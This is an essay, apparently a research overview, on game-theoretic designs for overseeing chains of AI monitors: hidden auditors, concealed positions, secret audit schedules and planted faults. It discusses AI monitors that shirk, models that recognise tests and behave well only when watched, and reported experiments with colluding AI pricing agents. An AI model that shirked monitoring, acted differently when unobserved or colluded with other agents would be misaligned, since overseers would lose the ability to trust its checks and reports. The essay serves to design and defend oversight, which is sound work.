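With a hidden auditor, level 3 can know exactly where it stands in the visible chain, but to be deterred from shirking it must believe there is at least a 0.2 chance of a hidden check on the case it is handling. An auditor that nobody suspects can catch level 3 but cannot deter it, so the overseer should announce that hidden auditors exist and conceal only which cases they check. Level 2 must also expect the announcement to influence level 3, because otherwise it would expect level 3 to shirk. Nobody checks the hidden auditor, so it needs its own reason to do the work.

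The designs also differ in what monitors learn from training. In a position-blind chain, no one penalises the last monitor, so a model that picks up any clue that it is last will score better by shirking. A hidden auditor imposes penalties at level 3, so training supports the belief the design depends on, that shirking may be penalised.

### Contributing without knowing one's place

Gallice and Monzón (2018), in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*, showed how hidden positions can prevent unravelling among players who each move only once. In their game, n players move one at a time in a random order, and each either puts 1 unit into a common pool or keeps it. At the end, the pool grows by a factor of r, and all the players share it equally. Because r is between 1 and n, each contribution benefits the group, but the contributor gets back only r/n of it.

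Before choosing, a player sees how many of the m players immediately before it contributed. It does not see how many have moved in total, though a player with fewer than m predecessors can work out its position in the sequence. The first player, for example, sees no earlier choices.

Suppose there are ten players, r is 2.5, and each player sees one predecessor. Everyone follows the rule "contribute unless you see a defection". A player that sees a contribution can infer that everyone before it has contributed. If it contributes too, all later players will do the same, and it earns 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. If it defects, all later players will defect, and it earns 0.25 for each player before it.

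If players knew their positions, some would break the rule. The tenth would earn 2.25 by defecting, the ninth 2 and the eighth 1.75, all more than the 1.5 they would earn by contributing. Contribution would then break down from the last player backward. But a player who has seen one contribution and knows nothing else is equally likely to be anywhere from second to tenth. On average, five players have gone before it, so it expects to earn 1.25 by defecting, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from contributing.

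The rule must also give players a reason to defect after seeing a defection, or the threat to do so would not be credible. With a sample of one, a player who sees a defection could restart the contributions by contributing itself. But it is probably late in the sequence, so with these numbers it would get back only about 0.92 on average for the 1 it put in. If r were above about 2.73, restarting would be worthwhile, but Gallice and Monzón show that full contribution would still be possible in an equilibrium where players forgive a defection with a certain probability.

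In general, full contribution is an equilibrium if

r ≥ 2(1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)).

Below this threshold, nobody contributes in any equilibrium. With ten players, the threshold is 2 if each sees one predecessor, 2.5 if each sees three and 3.3 if each sees five. Seeing more of the past makes cooperation harder because players learn from it that they are late in the sequence. An overseer of a chain whose monitors don't know their positions has the same reason to show each monitor only one earlier report.

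Players can still cooperate when they have some information about their position. Gallice and Monzón consider a signal that gives a player's position but is sometimes wrong. With ten players who each see two predecessors, the threshold is 2.2 if the signal is useless, 3.6 if it is right half the time and 7.6 if it is right 90% of the time. In the three-monitor chain, a monitor told that it was last would prefer to shirk only if a similar signal were right more than 80% of the time.

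Monitors can tolerate this much because each needs only one successor. Gallice and Monzón's players contribute to influence everyone who comes after them, so it matters how many players are left. A monitor checks because the next one might catch it if it doesn't, and later levels matter only because they give the next monitor a reason to check.

The same approach may extend to chains with several monitors at each level. *Efficient public good provision between and within groups* (2024) studies groups that move in sequence, where the members of each group choose at the same time. Full cooperation is again possible, because each member's choice can determine whether later groups cooperate.

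### Universal defection remains possible

Hiding positions makes full contribution possible, but it does not rule out universal defection. If each of the ten players expects the others to defect no matter what they see, a player who contributes 1 would get back only 0.25 and influence nobody, so nobody contributes.

As with a random audit depth, it remains an equilibrium for every monitor to shirk, so the overseer has to give monitors some reason to expect checking. In a chain of three monitors that don't know their positions, it would be enough for them to know that 30% of monitors always check. Each has a 2/3 chance of being followed by another monitor, so its chance of being checked would be at least (2/3) × 0.3 = 0.2.

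### Experiments with hidden positions

In *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, Anwar and Georgalos (2023) tested the theory on 96 people, mostly students, in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, the players joined new groups and chose whether to put ten tokens into a common project or keep them. The return, r, was 3. Players stated in advance what they would do for each thing they might see, so the researchers could compare their full strategies with the theory.

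| What players knew | Average contribution (tokens out of 10) | Players who fitted the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Two predecessors' choices, place hidden | 6.8 | 18% |
| One predecessor's choice, place hidden | 7.2 | 26% |
| Two predecessors' choices, place known | 5.8 | 26% |

Players contributed significantly less often when they knew their place in the sequence. After seeing two contributions, 82% of players contributed if their place was hidden and 74% if it was known. When places were known, the contribution rate fell from 84% for the first player to 60% for the last.

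But hiding players' places seems to have worked mostly on people who were not following the theory. When places were hidden and players could see two predecessors, 44% were conditional cooperators, the largest group, who contributed if at least one of the players they saw had done so. Another 32% always contributed. The 26% in the last row is also hard to interpret, because the theory predicts that players who know their places will always defect, and a player who was simply selfish would do the same.

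A later experiment, reported in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025), found no sign of the predicted pattern in the overall results. It put 85 students into groups of five. The players in each group moved in sequence, and each player's choice counted in a prisoner's dilemma against every other member of the group. Players saw the choices of the two before them, and the last three did not know their place in the sequence. With the payoffs used, the prediction was that players would cooperate after seeing two cooperators and defect after seeing any defection.

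Instead, they cooperated 37.6% of the time after seeing only cooperation, 38.8% after a mixture and 44% after seeing only defection, and these differences were not significant. The researchers estimated that roughly 30% of players followed the strategy in Gallice and Monzón's theory, with estimates from 27.6% to 33% depending on how they modelled the other types of player. In the best-fitting model, 48% were free-riders who never cooperated. The experiment had no comparison group that knew every position, so it can't show whether hiding positions raised cooperation.

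Riyanto, Roy and Wong (2025) did make that comparison in *Does position uncertainty foster cooperation?*, with 288 students in groups of eight. When r was 5, about five of the eight players contributed on average, both when they knew their place and saw all earlier choices and when their place was hidden and they saw only the last two or five choices. Contributions were much lower when everyone chose at once without seeing anyone else's choice. Seeing earlier choices therefore seems to have mattered more than not knowing one's place. Hiding players' places may still have helped over time, since contributions then declined less across the 40 rounds.

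These results only weakly support position-blind chains, but they are also an imperfect test of them. In Riyanto and colleagues' experiment, contribution did not unravel when positions were known, so hiding positions had little room to help. Hiding them might matter more for AI monitors that look further ahead than these students did. The incentives also differ, since a contributor in these games hopes that others will follow its example, whereas a monitor is trying to avoid a penalty.

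### AI agents that cannot tell a test from real use

A developer can make an AI system more uncertain about its place than a person could be, because the developer controls its memory. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study an overseer who must decide whether to deploy an AI that may have harmful goals. The overseer can't inspect those goals or punish the AI, but can run tests that look exactly like the real task and erase the AI's memory after each one. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting imperfect recall.

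If the AI could recognise the tests, it would behave well in all of them and badly once deployed, so the tests would be worthless. If it can't, it has to behave well with the same probability, p, in tests and in real use. Suppose the overseer deploys the AI only if it passes all N tests. An AI with harmful goals gains R by behaving badly in real use, loses 1 by behaving well there, and gets 0 if the overseer does not deploy it. Its expected payoff is

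pᴺ(R − (R + 1)p),

which is highest when p = NR/((N + 1)(R + 1)).

If R is 4 and there is one test, the harmful AI behaves well, and so passes, 40% of the time. With ten tests, it behaves well about 73% of the time but passes all ten only 4% of the time. With twenty, it passes them all 0.4% of the time. Tests therefore screen out harmful systems and make the few that pass behave well in most real cases. An AI that would rather behave well than not be deployed can be induced to behave well every time.

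The screening works even if the overseer cannot commit in advance and decides after the tests what would be best. Chen and colleagues contrast this with an AI that remembers its earlier tests but does not know how many there will be. With such an AI, an overseer who can commit to deploying it after a randomly chosen number of tests gets similar results. Without commitment, the tests are useless because of backward induction. At the last point where deployment could happen, the AI knows that the task is real and behaves badly, so an overseer who distrusts it would refuse to deploy it there. The same reasoning then applies to earlier points.

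Screening also works when secrecy is imperfect. Even if the AI sees clues about whether a task is real, an overseer who runs enough tests will almost certainly catch a harmful AI, provided that every clue the AI could see in real use also appears in some tests. The equivalent for a position-blind chain would be to ensure that anything the last monitor could notice about its file also sometimes appears in earlier monitors' files.

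The analogy is limited when copies of one model fill every level of a chain, because the copies do the checking themselves, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model the overseer does the testing and always recognises bad behaviour. Copies that cannot tell their levels apart have more reason to expect that they will all choose alike, and copies that expect this will shirk unless they care about the result.

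### Whether models can work out where they are

The main objection to both designs is that a capable model may see through them. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters with a hypothetical coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being harmful and passes 1,000 tests. If a harmful assistant wrote insecure code in 1% of tasks at random, passing every test would reduce the chance that it was harmful to less than 1 in 20,000. If a harmful assistant could recognise tests, it would pass them all, and the chance would still be 50%.

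Even a system that does not reason about its situation can behave differently when nobody is checking. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers measured the replication rates of digital organisms at particular times and tried to remove the fast replicators. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly at all other times. Similarly, training could teach monitors to shirk whenever a file has a feature common at the last level, even if they never form a belief about their position.

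Researchers have measured a closely related ability called evaluation awareness, which means distinguishing tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three closed model families the newest one scored highest. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is older than the current Claude models, so today's models may do better. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, which are closer to what monitors read.

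No one can read these scores directly as the ability to recognise the last place in a chain, but they allow a rough estimate of what such an ability would do. Suppose that monitors in the three-level chain recognise the last place as well as these models recognise tests, and that the strength of the clues follows a bell curve with the same spread at every level. Suppose also that each monitor allows for shirking by the others. With the usual costs and penalties, monitors would then shirk at these rates:

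| Recognition score | Last monitor shirks | Earlier monitors shirk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 6% | under 1% |
| 0.89 | 45% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 4% |

The earlier monitors shirk when they wrongly conclude that they are last, but the overseer mainly loses the last monitor's check. Even at 0.95, shirking hardly spreads among the earlier monitors, because they remain unsure of their position and the last monitor still checks in nearly a third of cases.

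Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test, but not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved only slightly differently as a result, though models may also recognise a test without saying so. It also cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests noticeably more often in one setting than in the other. Li and colleagues also point to experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with this awareness changed how models behaved on safety-related tasks. Recognising a test therefore does affect some models' behaviour, but the size of the effect in a monitoring chain is unknown.

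Li and colleagues found that every model they compared rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, mainly because of their style. For a position-blind chain, this is a reason to rewrite all reports in one format, so that a monitor can't infer its level from the previous monitor's style. Memory, time limits and available tools would also have to match across levels.

Hiding an auditor is easier because the overseer can wait until level 3 has filed its report before deciding whether to use one, so nothing in the file can reveal the decision. Level 3 can still learn from experience how often audits occur, but that does no harm if they occur often enough.

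Before relying on a position-blind chain, an overseer could give the monitors files from known levels and ask them to guess where each file came from. Accurate guesses would be strong evidence that the monitors can infer their position, but poor guesses would be weaker evidence that they can't, because a model may answer a direct question badly and still respond to the same clues while monitoring.

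## Secret check schedules

An overseer can tell every monitor its position in the chain and keep secret only which cases someone will check. In the billing-code example, the overseer might audit the reviewer on one day in three without saying which days. Game theorists call this an inspection game. They usually assume that the inspector wants to catch violations, so their results apply to an overseer that runs its own audits, or to a last monitor that has a separate reason to report.

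### One audit in three days

The first inspection game came from arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. The inspector must decide when to use these inspections.

Suppose the overseer can run only one audit in three days. Each day the reviewer either does its work or skips it, and it will skip at most once. An audit always detects a skip made that day, and the reviewer learns of an audit only after the day ends. The reviewer gains 1 from an undetected skip and loses 1 if the overseer catches it.

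No fixed day works. If the overseer always audited on day 1, the reviewer would skip on day 2 and gain 1 for certain. The overseer therefore has to randomise, and it can find the best probabilities by starting with the simplest situations:

- **No audit left.** The reviewer can skip safely, so it gains 1.
- **One day and one audit left.** The overseer will audit, so the reviewer works and gains 0.
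- **Two days and one audit left.** If the overseer audits now with probability p, skipping now gives the reviewer (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average. Waiting gives it p, because tomorrow will be safe only if the overseer has used its audit. The reviewer will take the better option, so the overseer does best to make them equal. This happens when p is 1/3, and the reviewer then expects to gain 1/3.
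- **Three days and one audit left.** Skipping now again gives 1 − 2p, and waiting gives p + (1 − p)/3. They are equal when p is 1/4, and the reviewer expects to gain 1/2.

The audit therefore falls on day 1 with probability 1/4, on day 2 with probability 1/4 and on day 3 with probability 1/2. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for any number of periods and inspections. It also proves that the best probabilities do not depend on how many violations the other side plans or has already got away with, provided that the penalty for each is proportional to the gain from it. This helps an overseer, which does not know what happened on the days it did not audit.

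### What the overseer gains from commitment

Suppose the overseer loses 1 from an undetected skip and 0.5 from one that it catches, since someone then has to review the code again. If it can't commit to a plan in advance, it will audit only when it thinks the reviewer might be skipping, and otherwise save the audit for later. In equilibrium, the reviewer skips in 90% of three-day periods, the overseer catches a skip in 20% of all periods, and the overseer loses an average of 0.8 per period.

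*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) assumes that the inspector can announce its randomised strategy in advance. The inspected party has promised to obey the rules, so it can't openly threaten to break them. If the overseer commits to the probabilities above, or to very slightly higher ones, the reviewer works as long as the audit is unused. It skips only if the audit falls on day 1 or day 2, which happens half the time. The overseer's average loss drops from 0.8 to 0.5, although it audits no more often and the reviewer's expected gain stays the same.

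A secret check schedule requires the overseer to commit to following it. On day 1 the overseer knows that the reviewer is working, so it expects the audit to find nothing and would be tempted to hold the audit back. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel or a similar device whose probabilities the other side can verify.

### When the budget runs out

A known budget of audits creates a kind of last round, because the reviewer can skip reviews without being caught once the overseer has used its last audit. If the overseer commits to its audit strategy in advance, every skip in the example happens after that point.

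However, the failure does not spread backwards as it does in a chain of monitors. On day 1, a 1/4 chance of an audit is enough to make the reviewer work, because it can wait to skip on a later, safe day. If day 1 were its only opportunity to skip, the chance would have to be 1/2.

Even so, a few inspections achieve little over a long period. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe someone who can dump one truckload of toxic waste in a river each day, while an inspector can watch the river on only some of the days. Suppose there are 20 truckloads, 20 days and one inspection. Being caught costs the dumper 1, and disposing of a truckload legally costs 0.5. The inspector's best plan is to watch the river with probability 1/2 each day until the inspection is used. If the probability were lower on any day, dumping would be cheaper than legal disposal that day. The inspector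 uses up the inspection in about two days on average, and the dumper's total expected cost is about 1, compared with 10 for disposing of everything legally.

Deciding whether to audit each case by a separate random draw avoids a last audit, after which monitors would know they won't be checked. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomising device, instead of a fixed number. In the running example, where a monitor does its own check if it has at least a 0.2 chance of being audited, an overseer could audit each of 1,000 reviews with probability 0.2. This would take 200 audits on average, and the chance of needing more than 240 is less than 1 in 1,000.

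Suppose the overseer instead fixed the number of audits at exactly 200, and the reviewers saw each audit as it happened. If the overseer had audited 190 of the first 900 reviews, each of the remaining 100 would have only a 10% chance of being audited, and the reviewers would shirk. An overseer with a fixed number of audits can prevent this by choosing which reviews to audit after all of them are in, or by concealing until then which ones it has audited.

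Separate draws can be worse for the overseer than a single audit with commitment. In the three-day example, a 1/3 chance of an audit each day also uses one audit on average. But deterring a skip requires a 1/2 chance, so the reviewer always skips once and the overseer loses about 0.83, whereas it loses only 0.5 with a single audit and commitment. To deter skipping altogether with separate draws, the overseer would need 1.5 audits on average.

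### The surprise-examination paradox

A well-known puzzle seems to prove that no surprise check is possible. A teacher tells a class that there will be a surprise exam one day next week. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would know it was coming. With Friday ruled out, they would know by Wednesday evening that the exam was on Thursday, so it can't be on Thursday either. The same reasoning rules out every other day. The teacher then gives the exam on Wednesday, and all the students are surprised.

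Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, reports that nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle had produced no consensus. He thinks most of them resolve it and that they disagree mainly about how to state it.

The students need only assume that there will be an exam to show that an exam on Friday would not be a surprise. But to exclude Friday and move on to Thursday, they also have to assume that the teacher's promise of a surprise is true. According to Chow, the announcement must then mean something like "there will be an exam, and you will not be able to deduce its date using this announcement". This statement contradicts itself, so the students cannot use it to work out what the teacher will do. *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics* (Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla, 2008) adds that the students should have concluded only that either there would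 be no exam or it would not be a surprise. The students dismissed the second possibility because the teacher had promised a surprise, but the teacher had also promised an exam.

In *To give a surprise exam, use game theory*, Sober (1998) compares the exam to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The students want their prediction to match the teacher's choice, and the teacher wants the two to differ. Sober concludes that the teacher should leave some chance of an exam on the last day.

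In one of Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla's versions of the surprise exam problem, the teacher must give an exam, and the students may make one prediction, on the morning of any day. If the last day comes without an exam, the students know it will be that day. In a five-day week, the teacher does best to give each day a probability of 1/5. The students then guess correctly one time in five, so the exam is a surprise 80% of the time.

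The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* objects to this solution because chance may pick the last day. The teacher therefore cannot guarantee a surprise. The result also depends on what counts as a surprise. If the exam is a surprise whenever the students cannot be certain of the date beforehand, the teacher can make it a surprise 99% of the time by giving Friday a probability of 1/100. But this makes the other four days more likely, so students who pick one of them can guess correctly about one time in four instead of one in five.

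This solution does not stop backward induction in a chain of monitors. The last monitor saves 2 by shirking whatever anyone has announced, and the argument about the chain starts from that payoff, whereas the students' argument starts from an announcement that cannot be certain to come true. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla also reject the comparison, defended by some philosophers, between the students' problem and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

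An overseer needs to keep the reviewer from knowing that a day will have no audit, as it would for the rest of the week after an audit on Monday. It does no harm for the reviewer to know that an audit is coming on Friday, because it will then do its work on Friday. If the overseer decided separately each day, with a 1/5 chance of an audit, the reviewer could never rule one out, but about a third of weeks would pass without an audit.

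### When predictable checks are better

A published timetable can be better than secret checks. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz study a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and a regulator that can learn the firm's quality only through costly inspections. Inspections motivate the firm, because the results affect its reputation, and give the regulator information it values. They find that the regulator should inspect at regular intervals if information matters most, and at random, with the same chance at every moment, if motivation matters most.

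Suppose an overseer either checks a system every ten days or checks it with a 10% chance each day. The average number of checks is the same. A fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for about five days with the regular checks and about ten with the random ones, because random checks sometimes leave long gaps. But with regular checks, the people or agents responsible for the system can predict when nobody will be looking.

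*Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?* (2023), by Ball and Knoepfle, finds that the best timing depends on what the work achieves. An agent works on a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown, and loses the job if an inspection reveals shirking. Regular inspections are best if work mainly brings a breakthrough sooner, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown.

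To see why, compare an inspection every fifth week with a 20% chance of one each week, assuming that an inspection reveals any shirking since the previous one.

- **Work prevents breakdowns.** Suppose the project has a 20% chance of breaking down in each week that the agent shirks, and none if it works. An agent that starts to shirk just after a regular inspection has only a 33% chance of facing the next one, because the project will probably break down first. With random inspections, the chance is 44%.
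- **Work brings breakthroughs.** Suppose the project has a 20% chance of succeeding in each week that the agent works, and none if it shirks. A shirking agent lasts five weeks on average under either policy. But an agent that works will often finish before a regular inspection is due, so the regular policy needs only 0.49 inspections per project on average, compared with 0.8 for the random one.

The purpose of code review is to prevent failures such as charging customers twice, which favours random audits of the reviewer. An overseer that mainly wants to know how many faults the reviewer misses has more reason to use a timetable, and it might add a fixed check whenever the model changes.

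Predictability can also help an overseer that cannot run enough audits to deter shirking on every review. In the running example, spreading 100 audits evenly over 1,000 reviews would give each review a 10% chance of being audited, which is too low to deter shirking. If the overseer announced that it would use all 100 audits on the 500 reviews of billing code, each of those would have a 20% chance of being audited, and the reviewers would do them properly. They would still shirk on the other 500.

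### A secret schedule is not a secret policy

The schedule determines which cases the overseer will check. The policy covers how often it checks and what happens to a monitor it catches. Random audits require a secret schedule, but they deter only monitors that believe checks are frequent enough, as with the hidden auditor described earlier.

If the overseer secretly audits 40% of reviews but the reviewer thinks the figure is 5%, the reviewer shirks, because 5% is below the 20% threshold. The audits then catch many skipped reviews that an announcement would have prevented. In arms control, *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) likewise assumes that the inspector tells the other side its procedures. Under reasonable assumptions, the other side then complies.

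A secret policy may also encourage monitors to test it. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models an agent that doesn't know whether its monitor can detect misconduct. The agent misbehaves partly to find out. Each time it isn't caught, it becomes more confident that the monitor is ineffective. The monitor also loses confidence in itself and eventually stops maintaining its skills. Replacing the monitor after a fixed term reduces misconduct, because what the agent has learned is then less useful.

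An overseer that can run only a few audits might still prefer not to announce how often it audits and hope the monitors overestimate the risk. That could work for a while, but monitors that learn from experience would discover the real frequency. An honest announcement is safer, provided the monitors believe it. The overseer could seal a randomly drawn list of cases in advance and open it afterwards, so anyone can confirm the overseer followed the schedule.

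### Telling AI agents about monitoring

Simply telling AI agents that someone is monitoring them may have little effect. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Both ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They could not talk to each other but saw past prices. The collusion scale ran from 0, the profit under full competition, to 1, the profit the firms would earn by acting as a monopoly.

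Some agents also read that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both, to make sure they were not colluding. The table gives average collusion scores from 20 runs of each version.

| Instructions | No mention of monitoring | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to cooperate | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
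| Maximise profit by colluding | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

When agents were instructed only to maximise profit, telling them that their behaviour was monitored reduced the score from 0.44 to 0.28, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this could be chance. The largest change was among agents given a hint to cooperate, which colluded almost twice as much when told that their thoughts were monitored. This increase is statistically significant but hard to explain, because it disappeared when the message mentioned both thoughts and behaviour.

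Reading the agents' reasoning would not have revealed the increase. When the same 7-billion-parameter model judged whether the written reasoning showed collusion, it gave almost the same probability with and without the message (36% in both cases). A 1.5-billion-parameter version, used only as a judge, did not detect the increase either.

The experiment is a weak test of deterrence because the message included no probability of detection or penalty, and nothing happened to agents that colluded. In terms of the inspection game, the agents knew that an inspector existed but not what its policy was. In a separate test, the researchers added a "warden", the same model with instructions to impose small fines that would keep prices low. Its fines took about 4% of the firms' profits, and the collusion score fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, a difference that was again well within what chance could produce.

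The model's size may also matter. When the researchers told the small model to avoid collusion, it raised its prices and earned less, which suggests that it did not understand how to compete. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction and charged almost exactly the competitive price. A larger model might also take messages about monitoring more seriously, but the researchers did not report how GPT-5.4 responded to them. To find out whether such messages deter shirking, an overseer would have to state how often it audits and what the penalty is, then carry out the audits and penalties as stated.

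## Planted test cases and secret rewards

If 99% of billing changes are sound, a reviewer that approves them all unread is nearly always right. By the formula from Luo and colleagues, deterring this behavior would take an extra penalty of 196 times the reward for approving sound work. An overseer can reduce the necessary penalty by planting faults. If it planted a fault in 10% of the changes, about 89% would be sound, and the penalty would fall to about 14 times the reward.

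*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) turned this idea into a contract. The 2010 draft opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting, and if she pays a fixed wage, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count to learn which report will earn his wage.

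Many organisations do something similar. The draft mentions airport security managers who superimpose images of bombs on X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where workers assess some images whose quality is already known. Rahman's 2009 draft adds police who send young customers into bars to see whether bartenders check their age. Researchers also stage misbehaviour in work on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users.

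### How large the rewards have to be

Suppose the overseer secretly tells the worker to put a fault in 5% of its billing changes, and the other changes are sound. A check costs the reviewer 2 and, for now, always reveals a fault. The overseer pays A when the reviewer reports a planted fault, B when it approves a sound change, and nothing when it gets either wrong. The reviewer's average results are:

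- 0.05A + 0.95B − 2 for checking;
- 0.95B for approving every change unread;
- 0.05A for reporting a fault in every change unread.

Checking earns the reviewer more than approving without reading if A is more than 40, and more than accusing without reading if B is more than about 2.1. At exactly those rewards, the reviewer earns 2 whatever it does, so the overseer would have to offer slightly more. The next table gives the threshold rewards for other shares of planted faults.

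| Changes with a planted fault | Reward for reporting a planted fault | Reward for approving a sound change | Average payment per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2.50 | 4 |
| 5% | 40 | 2.11 | 4 |
| 1% | 200 | 2.02 | 4 |

Rarer faults require a larger reward, but the overseer pays it less often, so the average stays the same. Ann's scheme, which pays the same wage for any correct report, costs much more. With faults in 5% of changes, the wage would have to be 40, and an honest reviewer would earn it every time. If the reviewer noticed only half of the planted faults, the two rewards would have to rise to 80 and about 4.2, which would raise the average payment to 6.

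Suppose 2% of the other changes also contained accidental faults. A reviewer that reported one of these would earn nothing, because the overseer hadn't planted it. The reviewer still does best to report every fault it finds, as long as it can't tell accidental faults from planted ones. About 72% of the faults it finds are planted, so a report earns 29 on average, while staying silent earns 0.6. A reviewer that could tell them apart would report the planted faults and approve the accidental ones. An overseer can reduce this risk by examining every reported fault and rewarding reports of accidental ones too.

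Planted cases can also replace a further level of monitoring. In the running example, the last monitor shirks because nobody checks it. Suppose the overseer plants careless reviews among those the last monitor reads, and imposes the usual penalty of 20 for each one the monitor approves. A monitor that checks notices half of them, so checking is worthwhile if at least 20% of cases are planted. The threshold is the same as before, but no other monitor has to do any work, because the overseer already knows the right answer for each planted case. The earlier levels then have a reason to check as well.

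### Virtual enforcement

Rahman explains why no contract can achieve the ideal outcome, in which the worker always does its job and the monitor never has to look. In the example, a monitor called Robinson oversees a worker called Friday. If Robinson never looks, Friday's pay can't depend on his effort, so Friday shirks. The owner also can't have Friday work every time and still expect Robinson to look, because Robinson could report good work without looking and always be right.

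However, the owner can come close. Suppose effort costs each man 1. The owner asks Friday to shirk 1% of the time and Robinson to look 1% of the time, without telling either what the other was asked to do. When Robinson looks, he earns 100 for reporting a lapse that the owner requested and about 1 for confirming that Friday worked as asked. Friday earns 100 if Robinson finds him working as asked. These rewards give both men enough reason to follow their instructions.

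Rahman calls an outcome virtually enforceable if contracts can bring behaviour as close to it as the owner likes. The rewards needed grow without limit as behaviour approaches that outcome, so a cap on rewards limits how close it can get. In the billing example with perfect detection, the owner must plant faults in at least 1% of changes if rewards are capped at 200, and in at least 10% if they are capped at 20. Very rare faults, like very rare audits, would also give a monitor few cases to learn from.

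### Why the regress can stop

By Rahman's main theorem on who must monitor the monitor, an outcome is virtually enforceable, whatever the people involved prefer, exactly when each way of disobeying it is detectable under some monitoring behaviour. The monitor's own shortcuts don't have to be detectable.

Suppose the reviewer is meant to read the whole codebase but reads only the changed lines and the functions they use. If this makes it miss some faults, its reports will differ from an honest reviewer's in some situation that the overseer can create, and the overseer can set rewards that discourage the shortcut. If its reports would be just as accurate in every situation, the shortcut detects faults equally well and the overseer loses nothing. The reviewer might then take a further shortcut, but the same reasoning applies. With a finite number of possible behaviours, the process ends at one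 that still detects faults and leaves the reviewer no profitable, undetectable shortcut.

The phrase "in every situation" matters because a shortcut that finds all the planted faults but misses other kinds is harmful, and an overseer that plants only one kind of fault would never notice.

### What the contract requires

Someone other than the worker and the monitor has to run the scheme. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had proposed making the monitor the owner, so that it profits from good work. Rahman objects that such an owner would never confirm Friday's effort, because the owner would then have to pay Friday for work already done. A worker who was also the owner would have a similar problem, because he would both set the trick questions and pay for the right answers.

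The monitor must not find out which cases are planted, so the scheme depends on how well a model can recognise a test. Traces of the instruction given to the worker are a particular danger. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examines probes that check a model's internal activity for signs of collusion. The probes seemed very successful on existing benchmarks, but they mostly detected the instruction to collude. A monitor might likewise learn to spot workers that have received an odd instruction, without getting better at finding faults.

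Planted faults also waste work and could do damage if they reached customers. Rahman suggests replacing the requested lapse with something harmless, such as asking Friday to change the colour of his socks. The equivalent in code might be an unusual comment that the reviewer has to report. It would show whether the reviewer had opened the file, but a reviewer could search for such comments without looking for faults.

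### If the worker or the overseer talks

Rahman acknowledges that the contract is vulnerable to collusion, because Friday could tell Robinson what the owner asked him to do. In the billing example, a reviewer that knew which faults were planted would collect its average reward of 4 without spending 2 on checks, so it would pay up to 2 per change for the information. Rahman shows that different payments can remove Friday's reason to volunteer the truth, but they can't stop Robinson from buying it. With a second worker, the owner can design payments that withstand collusion. An overseer of AI systems can do something simpler and plant the fault itself after the worker has finished, so that the worker has no secret to sell.

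Strulovici also objects that the overseer and the worker could collude against the monitor. Suppose the monitor reports a planted fault and is owed a reward of 40. The overseer could deny having planted the fault, and the worker may be the only witness. If the overseer paid the worker anything less than 40 to stay silent, both would be better off. A monitor that expected this would have no reason to check.

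Sealing a list of the planted cases in advance would make such a denial harder. The temptation is also weaker if the reward is a training score, since the overseer loses nothing by awarding it. But the overseer may have other reasons to distort the results. Strulovici (2020) makes a similar point about schemes in which a central authority compares the reports of several monitors. An authority with a stake in the outcome would need its own monitor, which would start another chain of monitors.

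### Rewards that the worker cannot see

Planted cases give a monitor a reason to look, but a monitor that finds deliberate misconduct could still take a bribe to stay silent. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) propose that the overseer vary the monitor's reward at random and tell only the monitor how large it is. The worker then can't tell how large a bribe it must offer.

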